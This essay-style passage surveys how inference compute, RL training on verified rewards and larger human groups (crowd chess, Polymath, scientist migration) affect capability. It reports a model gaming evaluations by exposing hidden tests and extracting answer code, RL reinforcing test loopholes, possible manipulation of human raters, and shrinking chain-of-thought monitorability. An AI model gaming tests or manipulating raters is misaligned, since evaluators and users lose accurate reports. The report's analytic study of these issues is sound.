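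AISI also tests whether models can break into simulated company networks, called cyber ranges. AISI reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete a range called The Last Ones, a 32-step attack that would take people an estimated 20 hours. It succeeded in three of ten attempts and completed 22 steps on average. A model with a 30 percent success rate has a 97 percent chance of succeeding at least once in ten tries, so extra attempts help a lot at this stage.

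AISI then built a much harder range, Zero Energy, with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both of these OpenAI models solved it in every completed run, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The testers had switched off the models' cyber safeguards. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives the number of runs and the typical cost of a solution:

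| Model | Runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

GPT-6 Astra reached the same result as the next Astra model at about 2.6 times the cost and in 2.8 times the time. No such ratios can be calculated for GPT-5.6 Sol, which makes this one of the best candidates for a qualitatively new ability appearing between one generation and the next.

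However, GPT-5.6 Sol may not have had as large a budget as the newer models. The abstract of AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) lists the three models but no spending limits. A failure after $50 would be much weaker evidence of GPT-5.6 Sol's limits than a failure after $5,000. Even a model with a 10 percent chance of success on each attempt will fail twelve times in a row 28 percent of the time, and an attacker could pay for more attempts.

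The newer model's lead is less complete in tests by the security company Irregular. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compares that model with GPT-5.6 Sol on FrontierCyber, in which models try to find unknown flaws in real software and hardware. The success rate was 14 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol and 63 percent for GPT-6 Astra on easy challenges, 15 and 30 percent on medium ones, and 17 and 39 percent on hard ones. Neither model solved any challenges in the top category, Elite. Here too the result would be easier to interpret if we knew how much computation each model used. But GPT-5.6 Sol evidently had some ability in the three lower categories, so repeated attempts might close part of the gap there.

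### Ceilings that come from the set-up

A model's performance may also level off because of its harness, the program that feeds it the problem, runs its tools and controls what it can remember. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol at first did badly on ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games whose rules the player has to work out. OpenAI then changed two settings, one to let the model keep its earlier reasoning and the other to condense older material so that the model could continue working.

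The model's score tripled. In one game, no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first level, but GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six with the new settings. Under the official harness it had been working without its own notes, so anybody who had only given it more time there might have wrongly concluded that the game was too hard for it.

Moghe and Chin (2026), in *Cost-Effective Agent Harnesses for Abstract Reasoning and Generalization on ARC-AGI-1*, made a more systematic comparison with an older version of the benchmark. Each of its puzzles gives a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to find the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second. They used one model throughout, DeepSeek V3.2 with its built-in long reasoning switched off, and changed only the harness:

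| Method | Puzzles solved | Cost per puzzle |
|---|---|---|
| Single answer | 15.5% | |
| Structured written reasoning | 30% | |
| Five explorers look for patterns, then another agent writes a program | 57.5% | $0.25 |
| As above, with fresh exploration when the program fails | 67.25% | $0.62 |

A program with the wrong rule usually fails on at least one of the example pairs, so the pairs can be used to check programs. Choosing programs this way achieved about 95 percent of what a perfect choice among them would have. The limiting factor was finding the right idea, and writing more programs from the same explorations soon stopped helping. Exploring the puzzle again did help, and was involved in solving about three-quarters of the puzzles that only the last method solved.

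Some of the public puzzles Moghe and Chin used may have been in the model's training data, but that can't easily explain the differences between harnesses, which all used the same model. Their results suggest that a low exchange rate is sometimes due to using the computation poorly. They also cite two systems by Jeremy Berman that evolve solutions over many rounds. The first scored 53.6 percent in 2024 with Claude Sonnet 3.5, at about $29 per puzzle, and the second scored 79.6 percent in 2025 with Grok 4, at $8.42 per puzzle. The second system had a better model but also a better method, since it evolved plain-language instructions instead of program code.

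Measurement errors can also make a model look too strong. METR (2026), an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, tried to estimate GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon on software tasks and found that the estimate depended heavily on how it treated cheating. In one task the model used intermediate submissions to reveal hidden tests, and in another it extracted source code that gave the expected answer. Extra time helps a model find such loopholes as well as solve problems, so when a score rises with the budget, evaluators need to check whether cheating contributed.

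### Better models that also use long budgets better

A deeper problem with most comparisons between generations is that a newer model's score combines its judgement at each step with its ability to use a large computation budget. After pretraining, developers use reinforcement learning, in which a model tries problems and the training strengthens whatever led to success. Much of this training now rewards long, productive reasoning, so it may improve both.

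In a chart that Ord reproduces, OpenAI's early reasoning models o1-mini and o1-preview scored about 8 to 13 percent on the first ARC-AGI benchmark, o1 scored 25 to 32 percent, and o3 scored 76 to 88 percent while using up to 10,000 times as much computation as o1-mini. Ord presents this as a case of computation growing 10,000-fold without a plateau, but the points belong to different models. The chart therefore doesn't show how well o1-mini would have done with 10,000 times as much computation, and that model's score may well have levelled off early.

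Separating the two causes would take models that differ in only one stage of training, each tested at several budgets. Developers can already measure the first stage, pretraining, separately. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) describes pretraining loss as a measure of how well a model compresses text before any reinforcement learning, so later training in long reasoning can't affect it. This loss is often expressed as perplexity. A perplexity of 8 means the model is, on average, as uncertain about the next token as if it were choosing among eight equally likely ones. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published the company's loss curve in response to a similar one from OpenAI, and both fall over time.

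In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), OpenAI found that models with lower perplexity after pretraining could do more without writing out their working, and that some changes in architecture had the same effect. Better pretraining can therefore replace some written steps. OpenAI was studying whether people can monitor models by reading their reasoning, which gets harder when the models write less of it. In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, draganover (2026) collects further evidence and finds a strong correlation. A correlation across models can't prove that perplexity alone is responsible, because developers tend to improve several things at once.

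Fewer written tokens don't always mean less thinking. draganover cites a press report that GPT-6 Astra is a looped transformer, a design that sends each token through the same layers several times. A looped model can take more steps in sequence before it writes anything, so part of its apparent gain in quality per token comes from extra computation that a token count leaves out. A fair comparison of Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol would have to count operations as well as tokens.

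### Who pays for extra inference

Two models may perform equally well, one through better training and the other through more inference, but training costs money once, while inference costs money at every use. Ord works out several consequences of getting most improvement from inference.

If a model needs more inference to perform well, fewer copies of it can run at first. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has estimated that the chips used to train a model can later run millions of copies of it. If each copy needs a hundred times as much inference, the same chips can run only a hundredth as many. The first systems to match people at a job might then cost more than the people do, which would slow their spread and leave time to study them. That delay could be short, though, judging by the fall in the cost of solving Zero Energy from $429 to $168 between two successive models.

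Users could also choose how much to spend on each question. Someone with a hard maths problem might pay for a thousand times the usual computation and still ask easy questions cheaply, whereas a tenfold increase in pretraining makes every answer more expensive, however simple the question. But richer users would get better answers than poorer ones, and the software industry's usual pattern of high initial costs and almost free copies would no longer fit so well. Stolen or freely downloadable models would be worth less, since whoever ran them would still have to pay for the thinking.

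Ord wrote when reports suggested that pretraining was running out of good data, and he considered a future in which pretraining had stalled. Falling loss curves at Anthropic and OpenAI show that it didn't, so developers have been able to improve both stages together. But his rule of thumb still poses a problem for laws that identify powerful models by training compute, such as the European Union's AI Act, which uses a threshold of 10²⁵ operations. By his rule, a model trained with 10²⁴ operations might perform like one trained with nearly 10²⁷ if it had 10,000 times as much inference compute, provided it didn't reach a plateau first.

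## Training a model on the results of its own longer thinking

A model that finds a proof on its ten-thousandth attempt is no better at finding the next one, because the search doesn't change its weights. Its developer can update the weights by training the model on the successful attempt. If the model can then find proofs in one attempt that used to take thousands, more thinking has led to better thinking, and the next search starts with a more capable model.

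### AlphaZero's loop

The best-known system of this kind is AlphaZero, which learned chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess) entirely from games against itself. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes the procedure. Like AlphaGo Zero, AlphaZero uses a network that assigns a probability *p*ₐ to each legal move *a* and a value *v* to each position, from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win. The network's settings start out random, so both outputs are useless at first.

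The program plays itself anyway. It picks each move using probabilities πₐ that reflect how often its tree search visited the possible moves. When the game ends, the rules supply the true result *z*. Training then adjusts the network to reduce

(*z* − *v*)² − Σ πₐ log *p*ₐ,

plus a small penalty on large settings. The first term pulls the value towards the actual result, and the second pulls the network's move probabilities towards those of the search. The adjusted network guides the next games, and the cycle repeats.

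Suppose the network gives a strong move a 5 percent probability, but the search explores its consequences and spends 60 percent of its visits on that move. Training then raises the network's probability for the move towards 60 percent. When a similar position next comes up, the network suggests the move immediately, and the search can use its visits to look further ahead.

AlphaZero overtook Stockfish after four hours of training. In a match of 100 games it won 28, drew 72 and lost none, although it examined about 80,000 positions a second to Stockfish's 70 million. AlphaZero played an enormous number of games in those four hours because DeepMind used 5,000 specialised processors to generate them. Training the network took only 64 processors, of a newer type.

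*Targeted Search Control in AlphaZero for Effective Policy Improvement* (2023) notes that search improves on the network's moves only while the value estimates are accurate enough, so the training loop depends on their accuracy. The Go program KataGo kept its blind spot for rings of stones through millions of practice games against itself because both sides shared it.

### Amplification and distillation

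*Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) describes a more general version of the loop. *Amplification* combines several copies of a model into a system that answers better than one copy does. *Distillation* then trains the model to give the system's answer directly. In the paper's version, a person splits a question into smaller ones, copies of the model answer those, and the person combines their answers. Once the model has learned to imitate the combined answers, it can serve as a better assistant on harder questions.

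In one test task, a model must work out where an item ends up after the same shuffle of 64 items is repeated up to 64 times. A model that can follow 8 shuffles can handle 16 if someone asks it twice, using its first answer as the starting point for the second question. After it learns to answer for 16 shuffles directly, asking it twice is enough for 32.

On five such tasks, the method learned almost as quickly as ordinary training on right answers, but used about twice the computation per question. It needed tens of thousands of examples of how to split questions, while ordinary training needed tens of millions of answered questions. A short hand-written program split the questions in place of a person, so the experiments don't show whether people can split real problems this way.

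AlphaZero's tree search is a form of amplification too. But AlphaZero also learns from who won each game, whereas Christiano and colleagues' method has no outside check on whether an answer is right.

### The same loop for language models

Developers of reasoning models use problems that a program can check, such as maths questions with known answers or programming tasks with tests. The model typically makes 8 or 16 attempts at each problem, and the verifier marks each attempt 1 or 0. A common method, GRPO, converts each mark *r* into

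(*r* − mean) / standard deviation,

using the mean and standard deviation of that group of attempts. If one attempt in eight is right, it scores +2.65 and each wrong one scores −0.38. Training then makes the tokens of the right attempt more likely and those of the wrong ones slightly less likely. Repeated sampling and long written reasoning do the job of AlphaZero's tree search.

Suppose a model solves a problem once in 10,000 attempts, and assume for simplicity that training on each success doubles its chance of solving the problem again. The first success takes 10,000 attempts on average, the next 5,000 and the one after that 2,500. After 13 successes the model solves the problem 82 percent of the time. The whole process takes about 20,000 attempts, half of them before the first success.

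A harder problem might need the same idea and another equally rare one. Before training, about one attempt in 100 million would have found both. If the first idea carries over, the rate is now about one in 12,000, and the training can be repeated. At a cent per attempt, the expected cost of a solution falls from a million dollars to about $120. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) gives this as the main explanation of how such training reaches problems that were previously out of range, because gains in the reliability of single steps multiply over a long solution.

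Skills don't always combine so easily. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) reports that practising separate operations on lists and similar structures did not teach models to combine them, while practising combined tasks taught both the operations and how to combine them. In *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, Park, Kaur and Arora (2025) trained models on a puzzle that involves combining given numbers to reach a target. The models could then handle more numbers than they had practised with, as well as new arrangements of operations. They learned balanced arrangements such as (50 ÷ 5) + (3 × 7) before nested ones, and stayed weak on right-nested ones such as 50 − (3 × (5 + 7)).

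### When the loop stalls

If all eight attempts fail, their rewards all equal the mean, so every score is zero and the model learns nothing. AlphaZero avoids this by playing against itself. Its opponent is always as weak as it is, and somebody wins every game of Go, even between two random players. A language model has no such opponent when it faces a problem far above its level, so its attempts can all fail.

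Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *RL Grokking Recipe*, tried to train a 4-billion-parameter model on problems it had never solved. They started with Manufactoria, a 2010 puzzle game about building factories that sort robots by their coloured tape, and turned it into a programming language no model could have seen before. In one family of puzzles, the program has to accept tapes that contain a certain sequence of colours. The model solved none of these puzzles in 128 attempts at each, and training it on pass or fail made no progress.

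The researchers then gave partial credit for the share of tests a program passed. This helped a little before levelling off, with fewer than one program in 10,000 passing every test. But when they then switched back to pass-or-fail scoring, the success rate stayed below 1 percent for about 450 training steps and then quickly rose to nearly 100 percent. Practising first on a related family of puzzles also worked, but practising on an equally difficult, less similar family didn't. On a harder family, even partial credit never led to a full solution.

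A faulty verifier can be worse than no feedback, because it rewards the wrong thing. Suppose a model finds a loophole in the tests once in 100 attempts and a genuine solution once in 10,000. Training will initially reinforce the loophole a hundred times as often as the solution, and as cheating becomes common, the model will produce genuine solutions even less often. Training can also reinforce flawed reasoning that happens to reach the right answer. *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?* (2026) proves that in some simple settings a good enough starting model learns the correct steps, while a poor one settles permanently on bad ones.

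### The case that training only saves attempts

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) questioned whether this training gives language models any new ability. They tested models on maths, programming and visual problems before and after reinforcement learning, with up to 1,024 attempts per problem. The trained models solved more problems with one attempt at each, but the base models generally caught up and overtook them as the number of attempts increased.

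In one experiment, they trained Qwen2.5-7B on 2,000 competition problems from a set called Omni-MATH, then tested it on 821 others and on MATH500:

| Training steps | Omni-MATH, 1 attempt | Omni-MATH, 256 attempts | MATH500, 1 attempt | MATH500, 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.2% | 69.1% | 34.5% | 96.2% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% | 74.4% | 97.2% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% | 75.4% | 96.0% |
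| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% | 76.3% | 95.4% |

Training almost tripled the success rate of a single attempt on Omni-MATH but lowered coverage by five points, mostly in the later steps. After 150 steps, coverage had barely changed, and three of the six training algorithms Yue and colleagues compared left it at or slightly above the base model's level.

On the 30 problems of the 2024 AIME, an American maths contest, the base model solved 23 at least once. The trained model solved 19, all among those 23. The base model also assigned high probability to the trained model's solutions, though the researchers checked this on only two problems. They conclude that training makes a model reach its existing solutions more reliably but adds no new ones. By contrast, training on a stronger model's solutions raised the share of problems solved at least once, at every number of attempts.

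Training can save surprisingly few attempts. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that after standard GRPO training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B solved 39.6 percent of OlympiadBench problems with one attempt, while the base model solved 38.5 percent with two. One attempt by the trained model also matched about two by the base model on MATH-500 and the 2025 AIME. But the two-attempt figure assumes a perfect checker to pick the right answer, and the trained model needs no checker, so for most users the gain is larger than it looks.

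### Replies to Yue and colleagues

One objection is that coverage counts lucky guesses. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses have a 64 percent chance of including the right one. In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) therefore counted an attempt as correct only if its answer was right and an 8-billion-parameter model judged its reasoning correct. By this measure, a trained 32-billion-parameter model beat its base model on the 2024 and 2025 AIME at every number of attempts up to 1,024. It showed no improvement on Minerva, which contains many physics problems.

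That evidence is weaker than it first appeared. *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?* (2026) planted errors in solutions and found that the judges often missed them, mostly approving any reasoning that agreed with its final answer. Guessing also can't easily explain Yue and colleagues' programming results, because each attempt had to pass a set of tests. When they read the base model's solutions to the hardest AIME problems it had solved, they found at least one sound argument in five of the six clear cases.

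Chen and colleagues offer a better explanation for the fall in coverage. If one attempt in eight succeeds, 256 attempts are almost certain to include a success, so further training on that problem can't raise coverage. But it can make the model use its most common methods even more often, and the rare ones that other problems need less often. In their experiment, problems the model already solved at least seven times in eight grew from 16 to 64 percent of the training. Between the fifth and twentieth passes through the data, single-attempt accuracy on two harder benchmarks rose from 37.3 to 37.7 percent, while coverage fell from 75.2 to 70.6 percent.

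Training only on problems where all eight attempts had failed raised coverage on the harder benchmarks above the base model's. This required changing the usual scoring so that failures counted against the methods that produced them, which makes the model more likely to try anything else. The method was much better at preventing the loss of solutions than at adding new ones. With 256 attempts, a more balanced version solved 63.3 percent of the 2025 AIME, against 53.3 percent for the base model, a difference of only three problems out of 30. On the other three benchmarks, coverage improved by at most 0.4 points.

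Longer training on more varied tasks may add more. In *ProRL*, Mingjie Liu and colleagues (2025) reported that prolonged training widened coverage on tasks where the base model did badly, including puzzles made of letters on a grid. The Manufactoria result is more striking because the model went from no successes to nearly constant success. The base model may still have had a small chance of success, though. If its success rate were one in 10,000, there would be a 28 percent chance that 128 attempts at each of the 100 test puzzles would all fail.

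Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, found that training made the same models less successful over many attempts on some tasks and more successful on others. After training on 48,000 maths problems, Qwen3-14B usually did better than before with one attempt but worse with 1,024, especially in mathematics. On BoxNet, a planning task it had rarely solved before training, its success rate rose from 3.8 to 9.9 percent with one attempt and from 34 to 51 percent with 1,024.

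They also sorted solutions to 240 questions by the strategy used. Training reduced the average number of strategies per question from 3.24 to 2.66, yet 12.7 percent of the trained model's answers used a strategy that appeared in none of the base model's 16 attempts. On one programming question, all 16 of the base model's attempts compared every pair of positions, while 11 of the trained model's 16 used a faster binary search. But 16 attempts are too few to show that a strategy is new, because a strategy that the base model uses 2 percent of the time has a 72 percent chance of not appearing in them. Cheng and colleagues prove that coverage can rise or fall even if training only changes how often the model uses strategies it already has.

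The same ambiguity affects Bangera and Gupta's *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026). Training raised the share of grade-school problems that their 1-billion-parameter model solved at least once in 256 attempts from 94.5 to 96.9 percent, but they found no improvement in the model's internal signals of reasoning errors. They conclude that the knowledge was already in the model before training.

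On balance, reinforcement learning in these studies mostly made occasional successes common, and lost some rare ones. But how often the base model found a solution matters more than whether the solution was "already in" it. Raising a success rate from one in 100 million to one in ten creates a qualitatively new ability in the sense used here, because finding a solution with the base model would have taken an impractical number of attempts. The studies also used models of 1 to 32 billion parameters and fairly short training, so they are weak evidence of how far a leading developer can take the loop.

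### What the loop costs

A mark of pass or fail carries at most one bit of information, however long the attempt. If the success rate is *p*, the average is

−*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*)

bits, which is 1 when *p* is one half, 0.08 when it is 1 percent and about 0.0015 when it is one in 10,000. At that last rate, 10,000 attempts of 16,000 tokens each would use 160 million tokens and return about 15 bits. Pretraining gets feedback on every token. At a perplexity of 8, a text of 16,000 tokens carries about 48,000 bits.

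Cheng and colleagues' main training runs made about 1.6 million attempts, so their marks contained at most 205 kilobytes of information. Learning that a particular proof works may be more useful than predicting thousands of ordinary words. But the limited information in each mark explains why developers prefer problems of middling difficulty, and why partial credit helped so much with Manufactoria. AlphaZero also gets richer feedback, because its search supplies probabilities for all the possible moves in every position.

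Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, found that performance follows an S-shaped curve as reinforcement-learning compute *C* grows:

*R*(*C*) = *R*₀ + (*A* − *R*₀) / (1 + (*C*mid/*C*)^*B*).

*R*₀ is the starting score, *A* is the ceiling, *C*mid is the compute that yields half the possible gain, and *B* is the steepness of the curve. If a model starts at 20 percent with a ceiling of 60 percent and *B* = 1, it scores 40 percent at *C*mid, 56 percent with ten times as much compute, and just under 60 percent with a hundred times as much.

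The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Postraining* reports that this work took more than 400,000 GPU hours, and that a much larger model overtook an 8-billion-parameter one while using a sixth of the reinforcement-learning compute. With a better starting model, the loop therefore takes less compute and produces better results. Jones saw something similar in Hex, where each network started with random play and improved during training until it reached a plateau.

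Ceilings are hard to predict from shorter runs. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) could not determine theirs with the compute they had. Cheng and colleagues fitted two curves to the first 200 training steps, one with a ceiling and one that rises by the same amount with each doubling of compute. The curves were almost identical over that range. When training continued to step 350, the model trained on maths stayed close to the curve without a ceiling, while the model trained on maths and code began to level off.

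### Without a verifier

In a field without a verifier, developers need another way to tell whether longer thinking has produced a better answer. They can ask people to rate answers, or train a reward model to imitate those ratings. Christiano and colleagues warn that a system trained hard on such a measure may learn to exploit it, for example by manipulating users into giving high ratings. If developers instead trained the model on its own most common answer, it would give that answer more often even when it is wrong.

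Splitting questions into parts avoids having to judge the whole answer, but errors in the parts can accumulate because each round of training copies them along with the answers. The method also requires the parts to be easier than the whole, and Bostrom doubts that they are for the hardest problems.

A model might learn judgement on problems whose answers can be checked and apply it elsewhere, but the evidence so far is mixed. Cheng and colleagues trained a Qwen model and a Gemma model on the same maths problems, and on many tasks outside maths one improved while the other got worse. Adding programming problems improved Qwen's programming but did not help on every task. They think training promotes whatever strategies worked on the practice problems, which helps on a new task only if it needs the same strategies.

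Sun and colleagues tested transfer within a single field, using programs that simulate bouncing balls. After training on six basic kinds of problem, their model solved 70 to 85 percent of new basic ones but only a few percent of hard ones. It solved 60 to 70 percent of problems that combined two skills it had practised separately, up from almost none. On problems that needed a different kind of idea, such as noticing that a ball's path repeats exactly, it still scored close to zero.

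## Large groups of people working on hard problems

Committees, universities and whole scientific fields all try to make more progress by adding people, and researchers were studying how well this works long before anyone could copy a program. The evidence is harder to interpret than results from tests with a fixed model, because each new person also brings knowledge and habits that the others lack, and occasionally a rare talent.

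### Crowds against chess champions

In 1999 Garry Kasparov, then the world's highest-rated chess player, played a game over the internet against more than 50,000 people. The crowd had 18 hours to discuss and vote on each move, and the organisers played the move with the most votes. Anatoly Karpov had easily beaten an internet crowd in 1996, so this time the organisers recruited four strong players, aged 14 to 19, to recommend moves. Many participants also ran chess programs and compared their findings on a bulletin board.

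One of the four advisers, 15-year-old Irina Krush, did the most to help the crowd work as a team. She kept an analysis tree, a running record of suggested lines of play and the replies that refuted them, so that people didn't repeat one another's work. For the tenth move, she found one that nobody had played in a recorded game and persuaded a second adviser to support it, and it won 53 percent of the vote. The crowd followed her recommendations on every move from then until the 50th, and grandmasters stronger than Krush began sending her their ideas.

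Kasparov won after four months and 62 moves, and said he had spent more time analysing this game than any other. He had also been reading the crowd's discussion. Computers later showed that the crowd could still have drawn after its 50th move. Although thousands of people had pooled their analysis, one misjudgement decided the game on move 54, when Krush and others on the bulletin board recommended giving up a pawn. The other three advisers had suggested two different moves, either of which would have drawn.

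Champions also beat crowds in 2014, when Magnus Carlsen checkmated a Norwegian television audience, and in 2024, when Viswanathan Anand defeated nearly 70,000 people. In 2025, a larger crowd drew with Carlsen after six and a half weeks (Michigan Public, 2025), although the organisers had predicted in Chess.com's *Announcing* (2025) that he would win by a wide margin. The crowd had 24 hours for each vote and advice from five coaches. The pieces started in one of 960 possible arrangements, which made memorised openings useless (TarjeiJS, *Magnus Vs. The World Hits 100,000 Participants, Breaks All-Time Record*).

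More than 143,000 people played Magnus Carlsen to a draw at chess, but they cast only 508,000 votes over 32 moves, according to TarjeiJS in *Magnus Carlsen Held To Draw By 143,000 Players*. That is about 16,000 votes per move, or one for every nine players. On the fifth move, 35 percent of voters chose a move that would have lost a piece for nothing, and a better move beat it by only 700 votes. Carlsen said the crowd never gave him a chance after the opening.

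The crowd drew with Carlsen, so it played far better than its typical member. But it had expert advice and a lot of time, and by 2025 anybody with a phone could run a chess program stronger than Carlsen. It would have been hard to stop people from using one, so the draw is weak evidence that having many players is enough to match a champion.

### Whether ordinary scientists matter

The Spanish philosopher José Ortega y Gasset wrote in *The Revolt of the Masses* that "astoundingly mediocre" people do most of the work of experimental science. The *Ortega hypothesis* is the stronger claim that science advances mainly through many modest contributions, on which the great discoveries depend. Ortega probably would have disagreed, because he thought that geniuses mostly build on one another and create a framework within which ordinary researchers can be useful.

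The sociologists Jonathan and Stephen Cole (1972) tested the hypothesis by looking at which work physicists cite. They found that important papers mostly cited other important papers, written by a small number of outstanding scientists. Even minor papers drew heavily on this group. The Coles suggested that science might advance just as quickly with fewer scientists.

Researchers' output is very uneven. Derek de Solla Price proposed in 1963 that the number of people who write half of a field's papers is the square root of its total number of authors, or 100 people in a field of 10,000. Most later studies have found even greater concentration. *The Collapse of the Soviet Union and the Productivity of American Mathematicians* (Borjas and Doran, 2012) counted the papers and citations of American mathematicians who published at least one paper between 1978 and 2008. The most common number of papers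 was one, and the most common number of citations was zero.

But citations are a poor record of who contributed. Experimental physicists seldom cite the many people who refined the instruments and techniques they rely on. Authors also cite famous papers they haven't read. Even a perfect record of influence wouldn't show what would have happened without ordinary scientists, who also teach the next generation and check one another's results. A better test is to see what happens when scientists suddenly disappear or arrive for reasons unrelated to their research.

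### When scientists disappear

From 1933 the Nazi government dismissed Jewish and politically unwelcome scientists from German universities, and during the Second World War Allied bombs destroyed many university buildings. Waldinger (2016), in *Bombs, brains, and science*, used both events to compare how losing scientists and losing facilities affected scientific output. A 10 percent loss of human capital lowered output by 0.2 standard deviations, and the effect lasted, while a 10 percent loss of physical capital lowered it temporarily by 0.05 standard deviations.

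Dismissing star scientists did far more damage than dismissing others, because stars attract other successful scientists. Losing the chance to talk with them may have mattered less. Borjas and Doran cite earlier studies in which Waldinger found that doctoral students suffered when leading scientists left, but that the remaining colleagues were no less productive.

In American life science, losing a star scientist seems to hurt close colleagues, but the star's field may benefit. *Superstar Extinction* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang) found that collaborators' quality-adjusted output fell by 5 to 8 percent after a star's death and did not recover. *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019) compared the specialities of 452 eminent life scientists who died while still active with similar specialities whose leading scientists had lived.

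After a star scientist died, their former collaborators published 20.7 percent fewer papers in the speciality, while everybody else published 8.6 percent more. Within five years the increase made up for the decrease. The newcomers mostly came from other fields, drew on different earlier work, and wrote an unusually large share of highly cited papers. Azoulay and colleagues found little sign that stars had kept them out by controlling grants or journals. Outsiders seem to have been reluctant to challenge a living leader, so a great scientist can improve a field's work and also discourage people with other good ideas from entering it.

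### When scientists arrive

Before the Soviet Union collapsed, its mathematicians had worked in near isolation for decades and had different specialities from Americans. They published 40% more papers than Americans on integral equations, but 94% fewer in statistics. After 1992 more than a thousand of them emigrated, 336 to the United States. These 336 were an exceptional group, and by 2008 they had gone on to publish an average of 20 more papers each than American mathematicians.

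Borjas and Doran compared mathematical fields that had many Soviet specialists with fields that had few. They used each American mathematician's earlier career to predict how much that person would publish between 1992 and 1999. The prediction for the quarter whose work most resembled Soviet mathematics was 5,062 papers a year, but they published only 4,015. American mathematicians as a whole published 8,875 a year, against a predicted 9,482. Soviet émigrés published another 371 a year, which brought the total to about 9,250, not significantly different from the 9,482 predicted for the Americans alone.

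If the émigrés had simply added their work to everyone else's, the total would have been about 9,850. The shortfall of 600 is more than three times the standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. Borjas and Doran attribute it to limited space in journals and a number of jobs that hardly changed. Mathematics departments that grant doctorates had 6,008 full-time faculty with doctorates in 1990–91 and 6,147 four years later, so the arrivals pushed some Americans into posts with more teaching or out of research.

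So the influx added little research labour, and a count of papers would miss some of what it did add. The Harvard mathematician Persi Diaconis had been stuck on one problem for 20 years and had asked everyone in America who might know how to solve it. Soviet mathematicians had done a lot of work on such problems, and one of them helped him. Americans also began to cite old Soviet papers more often, including papers that had been available in translation for years. These gains came from new knowledge, which more Americans with similar training could not have supplied.

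### Growing effort and growing teams

Over longer periods, societies have increased the number of researchers enormously. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, express the result as

growth rate = number of researchers × research productivity.

Bloom and colleagues' best-known case is Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of components on a computer chip. Keeping up that pace now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s, so each researcher contributes less than 6 percent as much to the growth rate. They found falling research productivity everywhere else they looked, including other industries and individual firms. In an earlier version of the paper, they attribute continued growth to large increases in research effort that offset the decline.

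The size of the decline depends on what one counts. Each doubling adds as many components as the whole chip had before, so engineers now add far more components per year than they did in 1975, and by that measure their productivity has risen sharply. We also can't tell from the figures why the same percentage gain takes more people. The easy improvements may have run out, or more people may be duplicating each other's work, and forecasters of automated research have to estimate the two effects separately.

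Researchers have also been working in larger teams. Wu, Wang and Evans (2019), in *Large teams develop and small teams disrupt science and technology*, examined more than 65 million papers, patents and software products. They scored each work with a disruption index, which for a paper is

*D* = (*a* − *b*)/(*a* + *b* + *c*).

A paper's disruption score is (*a* − *b*) / (*a* + *b* + *c*), where *a* is the number of later papers that cite it but none of its references, *b* is the number that cite both, and *c* is the number that cite only its references. A paper with *a* = 60, *b* = 20 and *c* = 20 scores 0.4. A high score is meant to identify work that made its predecessors less necessary. Small teams scored higher, and large teams more often developed existing ideas. The difference mostly held when the same person worked in teams of different sizes.

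Later studies found serious problems with the index. Petersen, Arroyave and Pammolli (2024) pointed out that reference lists have grown longer, which makes it more likely that a later paper cites both a work and something in its references. Scores therefore fall over time even if science is just as original, and team sizes have grown over the same period. In their analysis, the link between team size and disruption was very weak, and it turned positive for teams of eight or more. Holst and colleagues (2024) found that if a database has lost a paper's reference list, *b* and *c* are both zero, and the paper gets a perfect score as soon as anyone cites it.

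The index is therefore weak evidence that small teams have more original ideas. Large teams can do some work that no small team could, such as building a particle accelerator, but that is a different benefit from having better ideas.

### Dividing a mathematical problem

Mathematics seems harder to divide, and for a long time most mathematicians worked alone or with one or two others. In January 2009 the mathematician Timothy Gowers asked on his blog whether a large group could solve a problem together. He proposed finding a new, more elementary proof of the density Hales–Jewett theorem, which concerns a kind of noughts and crosses in many dimensions. A player who fills a fixed share of the cells, however small, must complete a line if the grid has enough dimensions. Gowers asked people to post every idea, even a half-formed one, instead of going away to work on it.

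The group, which became known as the Polymath project, had the outline of a proof after 37 days. By then 27 people had written about 800 substantive comments. Gowers said the process was to normal research as driving is to pushing a car. But the group was small, and many of its most active participants, such as Terence Tao, were already famous. Cranshaw and Kittur (2011) analysed the comments and found that a small share of the participants wrote most of them, though almost everyone contributed something influential.

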